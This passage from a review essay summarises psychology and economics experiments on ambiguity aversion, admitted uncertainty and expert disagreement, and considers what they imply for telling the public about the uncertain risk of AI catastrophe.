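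The result for unlikely losses, the case closest to catastrophe, is the hardest to interpret. Significantly more than half of the participants chose the unknown bag, which contradicts the fourfold pattern. Yet most of those who were not neutral avoided it, as the pattern predicts. Their median answer was that the unknown bag was as bad as a known 15% chance of losing €20, although they had no reason to think the chance was above 10%. The published percentages imply that about 39 of the 48 neutral people took the unknown bag when they first chose. If they truly didn't care, they should have split more evenly, so many of them may have slightly preferred the unknown bag, perhaps hoping it contained no chips of their colour.

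If the public reacted to AI this way, hearing that the odds are unknown would put off a minority and make little difference to everyone else. But this is a lot to infer from 73 people. A 10% chance is also far higher than most superforecasters' estimates of extinction by AI, and people may treat much smaller chances differently.

AI also promises benefits, so a bet with a likely gain and an unlikely loss may be a better comparison. Kocher and colleagues offered 69 people a choice between a bet with a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10, and a draw from a bag with unknown odds. The unknown bag was chosen by 58%, which could be due to chance. Nine further choices showed slight ambiguity aversion, with the median person accepting a known 12% chance of the loss to avoid the unknown one. Maffioletti reports a similar result from a laboratory insurance market, where vague probabilities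 of loss had only a weak effect on what people would pay for cover.

The rule with worst and best cases can reproduce the fourfold pattern if people are pessimistic about gains and optimistic about losses. Suppose the unknown bag could contain anything from 0 to 100 chips of the player's colour. With w = 0.6 for gains, a bet to win €20 is worth €8, which is less than a known 50% chance of winning (€10) but more than a known 10% chance (€2). With w = 0.4 for losses, the risk of losing €20 is worth −€8, which is better than a known 50% chance of losing (−€10) but worse than a known 10% chance (−€2). Even an optimist can dislike ambiguity about an unlikely loss, because the true chance could be much higher than expected but only a little lower. But this calculation makes the unknown bag as bad as a known 40% chance of losing. The people in the experiment who disliked it thought it was about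 as bad as a known 15% chance, so they probably had a much narrower range in mind.

### Competence and comparison

To explain ambiguity aversion, Heath and Tversky proposed that people like betting on subjects they feel competent in and avoid betting on those they feel ignorant about, even when they think the chance of winning is the same.

The 23 students in one experiment knew a lot about football and little about politics, or the reverse. They predicted the winners of football games and of individual states in the 1988 presidential election, and said how likely each prediction was to be right. They then ranked three bets with the same stated chance of winning: one on a prediction in their strong subject, one on a prediction in their weak subject, and a lottery. The strong subject had the best average rank (1.64), followed by the lottery (2.12) and the weak subject (2.23). If the students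 had simply disliked ambiguity, they would have ranked the lottery first, because only its odds were known.

The students overestimated how often they were right, so bets on their strong subject would have won less often than the lottery (60% of the time, compared with 69%).

The preference holds even when the odds are low. When 108 other students guessed the answers to questions such as which film would win the Oscar, many thought their guess was probably wrong. In those cases, they chose to bet on their guess over a lottery with equally low odds 61% of the time if they knew the subject well, and 36% of the time if they didn't.

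People will also pay more to bet on familiar subjects. In another of Heath and Tversky's experiments, 68 Stanford students priced bets with a $15 prize, for example that the distance from New York to San Francisco is more than 2,500 miles. Other students priced the opposite bet, that it is less, so the average price for each pair should have been $7.50 however much the students knew. They offered an average of $7.12 for bets on familiar subjects and $5.96 for bets on unfamiliar ones, such as the distance from Beijing to Bangkok.

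Heath and Tversky think the reason is credit and blame. A football expert can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks foolish after a bad one. *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) cites evidence that ambiguity aversion grows when other people are watching, and shrinks or disappears when onlookers cannot tell which outcome the person wants. In one such experiment, the prizes were two DVDs, and only the participant knew which they preferred.

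Moore (2010) reports three experiments in which ambiguity and competence had separate effects, so competence is only part of the explanation. Still, the competence effect suggests that people who build AI systems will be more willing than the public to act without known odds, because they feel they understand the subject. The football and politics results are a reason not to treat that willingness as evidence of good judgement, although AI experts have forecast recent progress better than outsiders.

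In 1995 Craig Fox and Tversky argued that people feel ignorant mainly when something reminds them of what they don't know. They reported that ambiguity aversion was strong when people assessed a bet with known odds alongside one with unknown odds. When separate groups each assessed only one of the bets, the aversion shrank or disappeared. Reminding people that somebody else is better informed can have the same effect as showing them a second bet.

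If this holds for public statements, the effect of admitting that the odds of an AI catastrophe are unknown could depend on whether the article also mentions a risk whose odds can be calculated. Adding that airlines can calculate the odds of a crash, for example, gives readers a comparison and may make them less willing to accept the risk from AI.

### Unknown and unknowable odds

Saying "nobody knows" also implies that no one else is better informed. In *Known, Unknown, and Unknowable Uncertainties*, Chow and Sarin (2002) tested whether this affects how people judge bets. They compared odds that the player knows, odds that someone else knows but the player doesn't, and "unknowable" odds, where the missing information is unavailable to everyone. People liked bets with unknowable odds less than bets with known odds, but more than bets whose odds only someone else knew.

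Fox and colleagues describe a bet on which of two apples had more seeds. People would pay more for the bet while the apples were whole than after another person had cut them open and counted the seeds. The bettors knew equally little in both cases, so the difference must have come from the other person's knowledge.

Heath and Tversky had found something similar with share prices. They asked 184 people to choose between guessing whether a random share would rise or fall tomorrow and guessing whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, without looking it up. A correct guess paid $5 either way, and 67% preferred to bet on tomorrow. Yesterday's change was no harder for them to guess, but anyone with a newspaper could have known it.

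Fox and colleagues think people dislike ambiguity only to the extent that the answer seems knowable. Suppose an urn holds three balls, each either red or black. One bet pays if a single ball drawn from the urn is red, and another pays if most of the balls are red. Someone with no reason to expect one colour over the other has an even chance of winning either bet. The majority colour is already fixed, but the draw also depends on luck. Even if only one ball is red, a player has a one-in-three chance of drawing it. Across six studies, Fox and colleagues found that people who disliked ambiguity preferred bets that depended more on luck. Describing the same uncertainty as more random or more knowable also changed how attractive a bet was.

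Chen's more practical explanation is that people suspect the experimenter of knowing what is in the urn. It is often wise to avoid deals with someone better informed, such as a used-car seller. To remove the suspicion, Chen let the participants create the ambiguity themselves. In 16 sessions with 418 people, each person picked one of two symbols, such as a heart and a smiley. They could then bet on a coin toss or on which symbol most of the others had picked. The symbol bets were more popular than the coin in 14 of the 16 sessions. Participants had no financial reason to state their preferences accurately, but a follow-up that paid people according to their choices gave a similar result.

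The participants may also have thought they could guess what the others would do. They tended to bet on the symbol they had picked themselves, as if they expected other people to be like them, so feeling competent could account for some of the result. Oechssler and Roomets found evidence for the opposite conclusion. They filled an urn using a device built by students who did not know its purpose, so nobody controlled the contents. Most people still avoided the ambiguous bet, at about the usual rate. Chen replies that the instructions told participants the device was there to make the contents unpredictable, which may have put them off the ambiguous bet.

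These experiments suggest that people would be more willing to accept an AI project if told "nobody knows the odds" than if told "the companies know more than you". The second statement can make people feel suspicious as well as ignorant, because a company that profits from a system and knows more about it than the public could be hiding a defect. But this prediction covers only whether people will accept a gamble, not which statement makes a catastrophe seem more likely.

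Both statements are partly true. AI companies test their own systems and see more of the results than outsiders do, but they have no measured chance of catastrophe to hide. A speaker could accurately say, "The companies know things about their systems that you don't, but they don't know the chance of a catastrophe either." The distinction also matters for policy, because a law can make companies publish what they know, but only further research could produce information that nobody has.

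### From small bets to a shared danger

Participants in Kocher and colleagues' experiment could lose at most €20, which the researchers had just given them, and the largest prize in Heath and Tversky's was $15. *Ambiguity aversion in qualitative contexts* notes that most studies of ambiguity aversion use contrived bets for money, so little is known about how far people show it in other parts of life. A bad bet also cost only the person who made it, and people may behave differently when their choices affect others. Chen cites research that found no ambiguity aversion in decisions about a charity project in rural India or a treatment for severe diseases.

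The experiments nearly always let people choose a bet with known odds instead. AI policy has no such option, since the effects of a ban on AI research are uncertain too. Someone who dislikes ambiguity could object to the ban as much as to the research, or could treat whichever option feels more familiar as the safe one. Experts on AI also contradict one another, whereas the experiments left the odds vague without presenting conflicting expert opinions.

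A choice between bets is also poor evidence of what a person believes. Students in Heath and Tversky's experiments preferred some bets to others that they thought equally likely to win. Similarly, someone might oppose an AI project because its odds of catastrophe are unknown, without thinking that this makes a catastrophe more likely. Experiments with health and environmental messages test more directly whether admitting ignorance makes a danger seem larger or smaller.

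## How people respond when a speaker admits uncertainty

Researchers usually study warnings by writing several versions of the same message, admitting uncertainty in some of them, and comparing the responses of people who read different versions. They ask how large the danger seems, what readers would do about it, and whether they trust the information and its source. Admitting uncertainty often affects these answers differently. For example, people can worry more without acting differently, or find a speaker more honest but less competent. The experiments cover hazards such as COVID-19, mobile phones, pig diseases and climate change, but not AI.

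### Perceived risk

Han, Scharnetzki and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tested five texts on 1,497 American adults in May and June 2020. The control text gave basic public health information and did not mention scientific uncertainty. A second added that scientists were unsure how far people could control the pandemic, how it would develop and how severe it would be. The other three expressed the same doubts and added, respectively, a reminder that such uncertainty is normal and that nobody could know these things, an optimistic passage about future advances, and an appeal to think of other people.

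People who read the plain admission of uncertainty rated their chance of catching COVID-19 within a month higher than people who read the control text did, and they worried about it more. Health researchers call this response ambiguity aversion, a term they also use for a dislike of unknown odds. The added uncertainty was about the pandemic as a whole, but readers seem to have applied it to their own chance of infection.

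The effects were small. Readers of the optimistic text scored 0.18 standard deviations above the control group on perceived likelihood and 0.27 on worry. The appeal to think of others gave similar results (0.23 and 0.20). Readers of the reminder that uncertainty is normal scored only 0.04 and 0.10 above the control group, differences that could be due to chance.

Han and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that the reminder neutralised ambiguity aversion. The relevant comparison is between people who read the reminder and people who read the plain admission, and these two groups did not differ significantly. If one text raises worry just enough to differ significantly from the control group, and another raises it slightly less and does not, this is no evidence that the two texts differ from each other.

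The same research group had tested the idea earlier, giving 2,701 adults in Spain one of three versions of a newspaper article about an imaginary pandemic. Readers responded no differently to uncertainty when the article presented it as normal (Han, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, *Communication of Scientific Uncertainty about a Novel Pandemic Health Threat*, 2018). The reminder is based on the theory that people mind ignorance less when nobody else is better informed, as in the bets on unknowable odds. This may still be true of warnings, but neither experiment gives good evidence for it.

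Someone warning about AI might not want the effect of reminding people that uncertainty is normal. The reminder could stop them from panicking, or it could make a possible catastrophe sound like an ordinary gap in scientific knowledge.

Experiments on mobile phones found less effect on perceived risk. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) reports an experiment from October 2003 in which 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck read a short text about radiation from phones and masts. The text said that an international commission considered existing limits adequate to protect the public. Half of the participants also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether the protection was sufficient. This added sentence had no detectable effect on how threatened participants felt.

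People who read about precautions, however, felt more threatened than those who did not. One example was that Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend a lot of time. Wiedemann and Schütz suggest that people take a precaution as a sign that the danger is real. In a second experiment, with 84 people, the sentence about uncertainty again made no difference, but a call to involve residents in choosing sites for masts lowered trust that the public's health was safe. If people react to AI in the same way, a proposal to slow its development may alarm them more than the statement that nobody knows the risk.

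*Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021) followed this up with three experiments on German students, each about a different kind of uncertainty: whether a hazard exists, how large it is, and whether the protection against it is good enough.

| Danger | Text without uncertainty | Text with uncertainty | Students | Significant effects of uncertainty |
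|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headaches from mobile phones | Radiation can cause them | Radiation is likely to cause them, but this is not proven | 109 | Text less clear; more doubt about the experts' competence |
| Childhood leukaemia from power lines | 2,400 cases a year worldwide | Between 100 and 2,400 cases a year | 113 | None |
| Long-term harm from mobile phones | Limits protect against proven risks | The same, but nobody can say for certain whether they protect against unproven ones | 122 | More fear |

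Perceived risk did not change significantly in any of the three. Wiedemann and colleagues had expected it to fall in the headache experiment, because the uncertain text cast doubt on whether the hazard existed. This result is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to admit that the evidence for an AI catastrophe is incomplete. But with only about 55 students reading each kind of text, the experiment could easily have missed a small fall.

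The experiment on long-term harm is the most similar to a statement about AI, because a developer might truthfully say that its safeguards work against known dangers and that nobody can be sure about the rest. Among students who read no explanation of the uncertainty, the admission raised the average fear rating from 1.8 to 2.8 on a seven-point scale. Among those who read an explanation, the average was about 2.5 with or without the admission. Wiedemann and colleagues found no significant difference in fear between students who read the admission with an explanation and those who read it without one, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining a gap in knowledge prevents fear. The explanation also made the text harder to understand.

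### Action

People who feel more at risk do not always do more to protect themselves. In the COVID-19 experiment, admitting uncertainty had no significant effect on people's willingness to follow 14 precautions, such as washing their hands and wearing masks. Intentions to get vaccinated were slightly higher than in the control group (0.17 standard deviations), but a comparison of all five groups found no significant difference.

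Questionnaires also record only what people say they would do. In *Willingness to Comply With Biosecurity in Livestock Facilities*, Merrill, Moegenburg and colleagues (2019) observed what people did in a computer game where mistakes cost them money. In each of 24 rounds, players on a simulated pig farm had to leave the barn for an urgent job and then return. They could shower and change on the way out and back, which cost about $7.50 of game money in lost time, or use the emergency exit and risk infecting the pigs. An infection cost them $50 plus that round's earnings.

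In the first experiment, with 118 players, the uncertain warning came from a new worker who was "70% certain" of an infection, and the certain warning came from someone with 30 years' experience who was "100% certain". In the second, with 178 players, the disease was either well known or poorly understood. For the poorly understood disease, players saw a best estimate and a range. The table gives the percentage who showered after each type of warning. Some players saw the risk in words, such as "low" for 5%, and others saw the number.

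| Stated risk of infection | First experiment, words | First experiment, numbers | Second experiment, words | Second experiment, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | – | 21.9 → 23.1 | 16.7 → 17.8 |
| 5% | 38.6 → 65.8 | 31.2 → 50.0 | 53.0 → 76.8 | 30.0 → 54.4 |
| 15% | 91.2 → 84.9 | 61.4 → 65.4 | 90.0 → 92.0 | 66.1 → 70.6 |
| 25% | 98.1 → 87.5 | 89.5 → 76.3 | 97.3 → 97.6 | 83.9 → 85.6 |

The rise from 38.6% to 65.8% is surprising because a literal reading of the uncertain warning makes infection less likely. If there is a 70% chance that the disease is present and a 5% chance of catching it if it is, the overall chance is 3.5%. At a stated risk of 25%, players did become less careful when the warning was uncertain. But the first experiment changed both the messenger and the certainty of the warning, so some players may have trusted the new worker less.

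The second experiment avoids this problem, and it again found a large rise at 5% and no fall at 25%. Uncertainty may have mattered most at 5% because of the costs in the game. Counting only the fixed $50 loss, a shower costing $7.50 pays for itself on average once the chance of infection reaches 15%. Players also lost the round's earnings, so the actual break-even chance was somewhat lower. A known risk of 5% is too small to justify the shower, but when the 5% came with a range from "very low" to "medium", or 1% to 15%, the risk might have been large enough. At 25%, showering was clearly worthwhile and most players already did it.

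This would make admitted uncertainty most persuasive to people who are close to changing their minds. But the effect may not be reliable even in games of this kind. Merrill and colleagues report that players in their earlier simulation invested more in protecting their pigs when they were less uncertain about disease in the region.

A player who showers also protects the pigs whatever anyone else does. Slowing AI development is more like cutting greenhouse gas emissions, because one country's restraint may achieve little unless others join in. In experiments where people must cooperate to prevent a catastrophe, uncertainty makes them less likely to prevent it.

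Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, players could pay into a shared fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had kept. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it would be a random amount from $0 to $240, averaging $120.

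Nine of the ten groups who knew the threshold reached $120, compared with three of the ten who did not. Across all the values the threshold could take, the groups who faced an uncertain one had a 42% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. They still paid in $101 on average, only about 15% less than the other groups' $119, but this was enough to leave most of them short of $120.

The game's rules explain why a known threshold helps. Suppose the threshold is $120 and the other five players have paid in $100 between them. If the sixth player pays $20 of their $40, they keep the other $20. If they pay only $18, they trigger the catastrophe and are left with $2.20, so the last $2 is clearly worth paying.

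When the threshold is uncertain, no single payment determines whether the fund succeeds. Suppose each of six players has paid $10, so the fund holds $60 and has a 25% chance of being large enough. A player who stops there ends with $9.75 on average. Paying another $2 raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point and lowers the player's average to $9.31. The other five gain about $1.13 between them, so the payment makes the group better off but the player who makes it worse off.

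Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether better information partway through could help. Some groups learned in the sixth round that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and four out of ten reached $120. Others learned that it was between $108 and $132, and seven out of ten reached $120. With so few groups, even the large improvement from three out of ten to seven could be due to chance.

An earlier one-round game by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, which Hurlstone and colleagues summarise, gave an even sharper result. Each group avoided catastrophe if its players bought enough poker chips. When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, 80% of groups succeeded. That fell to 40% when the threshold was anywhere from 145 to 155, and to zero when the range was 140 to 160 or wider.

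AI may have a similar threshold, since nobody knows how capable a system could become before people lost control of it. If governments behaved like the players, agreeing that the threshold exists would not make them stop short of it unless they also knew quite precisely where it was. Still, Hurlstone and colleagues note that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold, so a speaker has some reason to mention a possible point of no return even without knowing where it is.

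But the players had more information than anyone has about AI. They knew that missing the threshold would bring a catastrophe and that every amount in the range was equally likely, so they faced risk in the narrow sense. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, a review of this kind of research, reports that groups in some studies did worse when the odds of different thresholds were also unknown, while other studies found no significant difference.

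People may also respond differently to doubts about a danger and doubts about its remedy. In *Communicating Ambiguity About Vaccine Effectiveness Reduces Vaccination Intentions*, Han, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2016) found that people were less willing to have a flu vaccine after learning that its effectiveness was uncertain. In the COVID-19 experiment, by contrast, uncertainty about the pandemic did not make people less willing to be vaccinated. Someone who says that nobody knows how dangerous AI is, or whether a treaty would make it safer, expresses both kinds of doubt. Doubt about the treaty could weaken support for it even if doubt about the danger does not.

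### Trust

Admitting uncertainty seems, on average, to make little difference to how much people trust a speaker, though many scientists fear it will make people trust them less. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had individually found no effect, and found no overall effect on trust in whoever provided the information. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) drew on 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in practice.

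*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) measured trust in published figures separately from trust in their source. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

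The table shows the combined results of the four experiments as differences, in standard deviations, from people who saw no mention of uncertainty.

| | Range added | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Both formats made people trust the figure less, but the sentence reduced trust much more than the range did. Some loss of trust may be reasonable, since someone who had assumed that the government knows exactly how many people are unemployed should trust the figure less on learning that it doesn't. Readers of the sentence also had to guess how large the error might be, which the range showed. Trust in the people who produced the figures fell only slightly, even with the sentence.

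In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, or changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot", but this made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. People may not know whether a range of 142,000 is wide for an unemployment figure, but they should be able to tell "slightly" from "a lot". They seem to have noticed that there was uncertainty without paying much attention to how much. If the same is true of AI, listeners might react in much the same way to an expert who is slightly unsure of an estimate and one who thinks no estimate is possible.

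In a further test on the BBC News website in October 2019, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real story about unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to the rate of 3.9% made the figure seem more uncertain but did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. This is good evidence that the laboratory result for ranges holds in practice. The test did not include the more damaging sentence, only the word "estimated", which people hardly noticed in the laboratory either.

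Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared persuasive messages with balanced ones. The persuasive messages argued for one choice. The balanced messages gave benefits and risks, admitted uncertainties, described the quality of the evidence and corrected likely misunderstandings, so the two types differed in more than whether they admitted uncertainty. In April 2021, 1,959 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine read one of the two messages about vaccination, and trusted them about equally. In a second study, 1,034 people read about plans for a nuclear power station, and those who read the balanced message trusted it slightly more (4.92 out of 7, compared with 4.70).

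In both studies, the balanced messages' benefit appeared mainly among people who were sceptical or neutral about vaccines or nuclear power. People who already strongly favoured vaccination trusted the persuasive message slightly more. Because the balanced messages differed from the persuasive ones in several ways, the studies can't show how much of the benefit came from admitting uncertainty.

The persuasive message about nuclear power produced more support for the new power station, even though people trusted it less. Similarly, a warning about AI that includes the reasons for doubt could earn more trust from sceptics but win less support for regulation than a one-sided warning.

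An average effect near zero could also hide two opposite reactions. Johnson and Slovic (1994), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, found both reactions in a series of studies in Oregon. They wrote imaginary news stories in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cancer risk from a chemical in drinking water. One version gave a risk of one in a thousand. Another gave that figure as the most likely value but added that the real risk might be anywhere from zero to one in a hundred.

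Among 56 people who noticed the range in the story they read, 66% agreed that discussing the uncertainty made the agency seem more honest, and 34% agreed that it made the agency seem less competent. When Johnson and Slovic discussed the stories with 13 people in two groups, one participant summed up both reactions with "The honest imbeciles: The EPA." Some participants instead suspected a cover-up or thought the agency was protecting itself. Others said they had always assumed the government did not know what it was doing and were glad to hear it admit this.

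The percentages may overstate the effect because they come from asking people how the range had affected them. When Johnson and Slovic instead compared separate groups who read stories with and without a range, they found no clear difference in how honest the information seemed. In a later study with 217 people, they set the story in the readers' own city, explained where the uncertainty came from and added that uncertainty is typical of science. The range had no significant effect on ratings of the agency's honesty or competence. People's existing views, such as how serious they thought local environmental problems were, predicted those ratings far better.

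Readers who agreed that good science normally produces a range of estimates were less worried and less likely to see the range as a sign of incompetence. This correlation does not show that telling other people that ranges are normal would change their reaction, because people who already understand and trust science may be both more likely to agree with the statement and less likely to think badly of the agency.

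For AI, doubts about competence could be the larger problem. Many of the experts who say they can't estimate the risk from AI are also building it, whereas an agency that is unsure about a chemical usually didn't make it. People expect engineers to know whether their products are safe, so the admission could sound alarming as well as honest.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the ranges included higher risks than the single figures people were given. Johnson and Slovic's range ran from zero to one in 100, while their single figure was one in 1,000. In one of their studies, 34% of people who read a range rated the risk as high, compared with 14% of those who read a single figure. That response is reasonable, because someone who thought every value in the range equally likely would expect a risk of one in 200, five times the single figure. On the simulated pig farm, the range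 also included risks well above the best estimate of 5%, and players took more care.

In the power-line experiment, by contrast, the single figure of 2,400 cases was also the top of the range, so the uncertain text introduced no worse possibility, and perceived risk did not rise. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the effect of saying "nobody knows" about AI will depend on what listeners already believed. Someone who had accepted Hubinger's "greater than 10%" might become less worried, while someone who had never thought about the danger might become more worried.

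There is better evidence that words and numbers have different effects, at least on trust. Van der Bles and colleagues randomly assigned people to see uncertainty expressed in words or as a numerical range, and the words reduced trust more. Wiedemann and colleagues describe a related study by Howe and colleagues, in which people accepted a message about sea-level rise more readily when it also gave the best and worst cases. Adding that scientists could not fully quantify the uncertainty removed this advantage.

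Describing a risk in words instead of numbers doesn't necessarily weaken a warning. In Merrill and colleagues' first experiment, 77.7% of players showered when they saw the risk in words, compared with 62.3% when they saw a number. A speaker who cannot defend any range for the probability of AI catastrophe can most safely assume that admitting this will slightly reduce trust. But van der Bles and colleagues tested a sentence attached to a precise official figure, and saying that no figure exists might have a different effect.

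Existing attitudes probably matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Kerr and colleagues found that balanced messages worked better with sceptics. Dries, McDowell and colleagues expected admitted uncertainty to reduce trust more when the evidence supported what people already believed. Their 2025 paper, *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, reports that the effect did depend on this match. But when van der Bles and colleagues added uncertainty to a figure for migration to Britain, supporters and opponents of migration responded alike.

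The two findings may be compatible, because we cannot tell from someone's attitude to migration whether a particular figure matched what they expected. If the pattern holds for AI, people who already fear AI may dislike hearing a speaker admit doubt, while people who think the danger is exaggerated may trust the speaker more for it.

There is only weak evidence that worry about COVID-19 rose because the threat felt personal to readers, who could have caught the disease that week. Mobile phone radiation is also a personal threat, and nearly all the German students owned a phone, but uncertainty did not raise their perceived risk. Johnson and Slovic moved their story to the readers' own city, partly to make readers care more about it, and the effects of uncertainty weakened, though they also changed other parts of the story.

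Differences between age groups give the idea some support. In the COVID-19 experiment, people over 50, who were in more danger from the disease, generally intended to take more precautions after reading the texts that mentioned uncertainty than after reading the control text, while younger people intended to take fewer. But Han and colleagues examined several such characteristics without a firm prediction, and they warn that the result may be due to chance.

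The results on action may differ because players in the pig farm game could protect themselves cheaply without anyone's help, while players in the climate games depended on one another. Uncertainty often made the pig farm players more careful, but it made success less likely in the climate games. This fits the incentives in each game, but no experiment described here varied only whether one person's action was enough. A member of the public cannot make AI safe alone and has to rely on governments and companies, which are tempted, as the climate players were, to leave the work to others.

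## How people respond when experts disagree

Experiments on admitted uncertainty usually feature one speaker who expresses some doubt. People who follow the AI debate are more likely to hear confident speakers contradict one another. Yampolskiy, for example, puts the risk of catastrophe at 99.99%, while Huang puts it at 0%. Listeners then have to decide whom to believe as well as how worried to be.

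### Imprecision and conflict

Suppose a city asks two advisers for the chance that a severe hurricane will hit it in the next 50 years. Both might say between 1/4 and 3/4, or one might say 1/4 and the other 3/4. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) uses a similar example to distinguish imprecision, in which experts agree only on a range, from conflict, in which each expert gives a different figure.

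Both replies can lead to the same average. Someone who trusts the conflicting advisers equally would average ¼ and ¾ to get ½. Someone who hears the range and has no reason to favour either end would take the middle, which is also ½. If the city goes by the average chance, it should spend the same amount on sea walls in either case.

However, the best way for the city to learn more might depend on whether its advisers agree. If they agree on a range, the evidence is probably thin and only new research will help. If they contradict each other, one of them may have made a mistake or missed something, so asking them to compare their reasons may help. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked worried and sceptical forecasters of AI risk to do this, neither side changed its forecasts much.

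People readily distinguish experts who disagree from experts who give the same imprecise estimate. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (Smithson, 2015) describes an online study in which 84% of 395 North Americans thought that two different single figures showed more disagreement than two identical ranges. Most also saw disagreement when one expert's range lay inside the other's, even if both had the same midpoint. If one AI expert says "5% to 15%" and another says "1% to 19%", listeners may think they disagree even though both ranges centre on 10%.

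### The pull of the higher figure

Viscusi, Magat and Huber tested how people combine two conflicting studies of the same danger in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information* (1991). They recruited 646 adults at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked them to imagine moving to one of two areas where pollution caused a disease. For Area A, participants read two studies with different results. Area B had a known risk, which a computer program then raised or lowered until the participant found the two areas equally bad.

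The two studies' estimates of nerve disease risk always averaged 175 cases per million, so anyone who gave them equal weight would have answered 175. When the estimates were 150 and then 200, the mean answer was 178. When they were 110 and then 240, the mean was 191, and 13 of 58 people answered 240, apparently giving the lower estimate no weight.

In these results, the wider disagreement made the danger seem larger, but the higher figure came last both times, so the order may have contributed. When Viscusi and colleagues reversed the wide pair, the mean fell to 170. They also tried both orders while telling people that the second study was more recent.

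| Order of the wide pair | Second study described as later? | People | Mean answer | Answered 240 | Answered 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | No | 58 | 191 | 13 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | No | 29 | 170 | 1 | 4 |
| 110, then 240 | Yes | 94 | 197 | 23 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | Yes | 74 | 159 | 0 | 18 |

Across the two orders, the average answer was 181 without dates and 178 with them, so the disagreement made the risk seem only 2% to 3% higher than the midpoint of 175. A minority of participants produced most of the large shifts. Without the 13 people who answered 240, the first group averaged 177. In the last group, the 56 people who did not answer 110 averaged exactly 175.

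It makes sense to trust a later study more, since it may use better methods. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Risk Communication* (Viscusi and Magat, 1991), a report to the EPA on the same participants, estimates that they gave the later study about twice the weight of the earlier one. Without dates, participants had less reason to favour the second figure, although some may have assumed it was newer.

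The high end of a disagreement may also affect people more than the low end. In a separate test, participants read that studies of a fatal cancer put the risk at 130 cases per million on average. When the results ranged from 105 to 135, the mean answer was 130. When they ranged from 125 to 155, the mean was significantly higher, although both ranges were equally wide.

These answers show which known risk people found as bad as the disputed one. That risk is close to the one they believed Area A had, but their answers could also reflect a dislike of not knowing. The researchers had also told participants that both areas were safer than where they lived, to avoid alarming them. A warning about AI includes no such reassurance, so reactions to it could be stronger.

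*Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1999) reports a later survey about environmental risks, in which people again gave extra weight to the higher estimate, whichever source it came from. This tendency was strongest when experts disagreed. Smokers gave the higher estimate less weight than non-smokers and were more likely to take a simple average. People who already live with a well-known danger may be harder to alarm, though smokers differ from non-smokers in many other ways.

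Professionals also seem to react to disagreement. Cabantous and colleagues asked 80 American insurers, about two-thirds of them actuaries, to set yearly premiums for imaginary homes that might suffer $100,000 of damage from fire, flood or a hurricane. Two risk-modelling firms either agreed that the yearly chance was 1%, agreed that it was between 0.5% and 2%, or disagreed, with one saying 0.5% and the other 2%. On average, insurers charged 25% more for the range and 30% more for the disagreement than they did for the agreed 1%.

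Cabantous and colleagues conclude that the insurers were averse to ambiguity, but much of the increase could come from how the insurers averaged the two estimates. The researchers chose 1% because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, twice the first and half the second. The ordinary average is 1.25%, so an insurer who used it would charge 25% more even if they were indifferent to ambiguity.

The researchers tried to allow for this, but they miscalculated the average loss as $1,125 instead of $1,250 (1.25% of $100,000). This made the insurers' extra charge for ambiguity look larger than it was. The median premiums still suggest some aversion to ambiguity, especially to disagreement. They were $1,000 for the agreed 1%, $1,500 for the range and $1,925 for the disagreement.

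On average, insurers charged 4.5% more for disagreement than for a range, a difference that could be due to chance. They charged 8.5% more for floods and 13.9% more for hurricanes, but neither difference was statistically significant. For fire they charged 8.3% less, and that difference was just significant. This is weak evidence that disagreement makes a catastrophe seem worse than a range does.

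### Doubts about the experts

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two sources who agreed on something vague to two who contradicted each other, and thought the contradictory sources less credible. But preferences split almost evenly when the outcome was bad, and people preferred the sources who disagreed when a bad outcome was likely. This may be because disagreement lets people hope that the more optimistic source is right.

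The loss of credibility did not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad. If this carries over to AI, public disagreement would make experts look less reliable without necessarily making people more or less willing to accept the danger.

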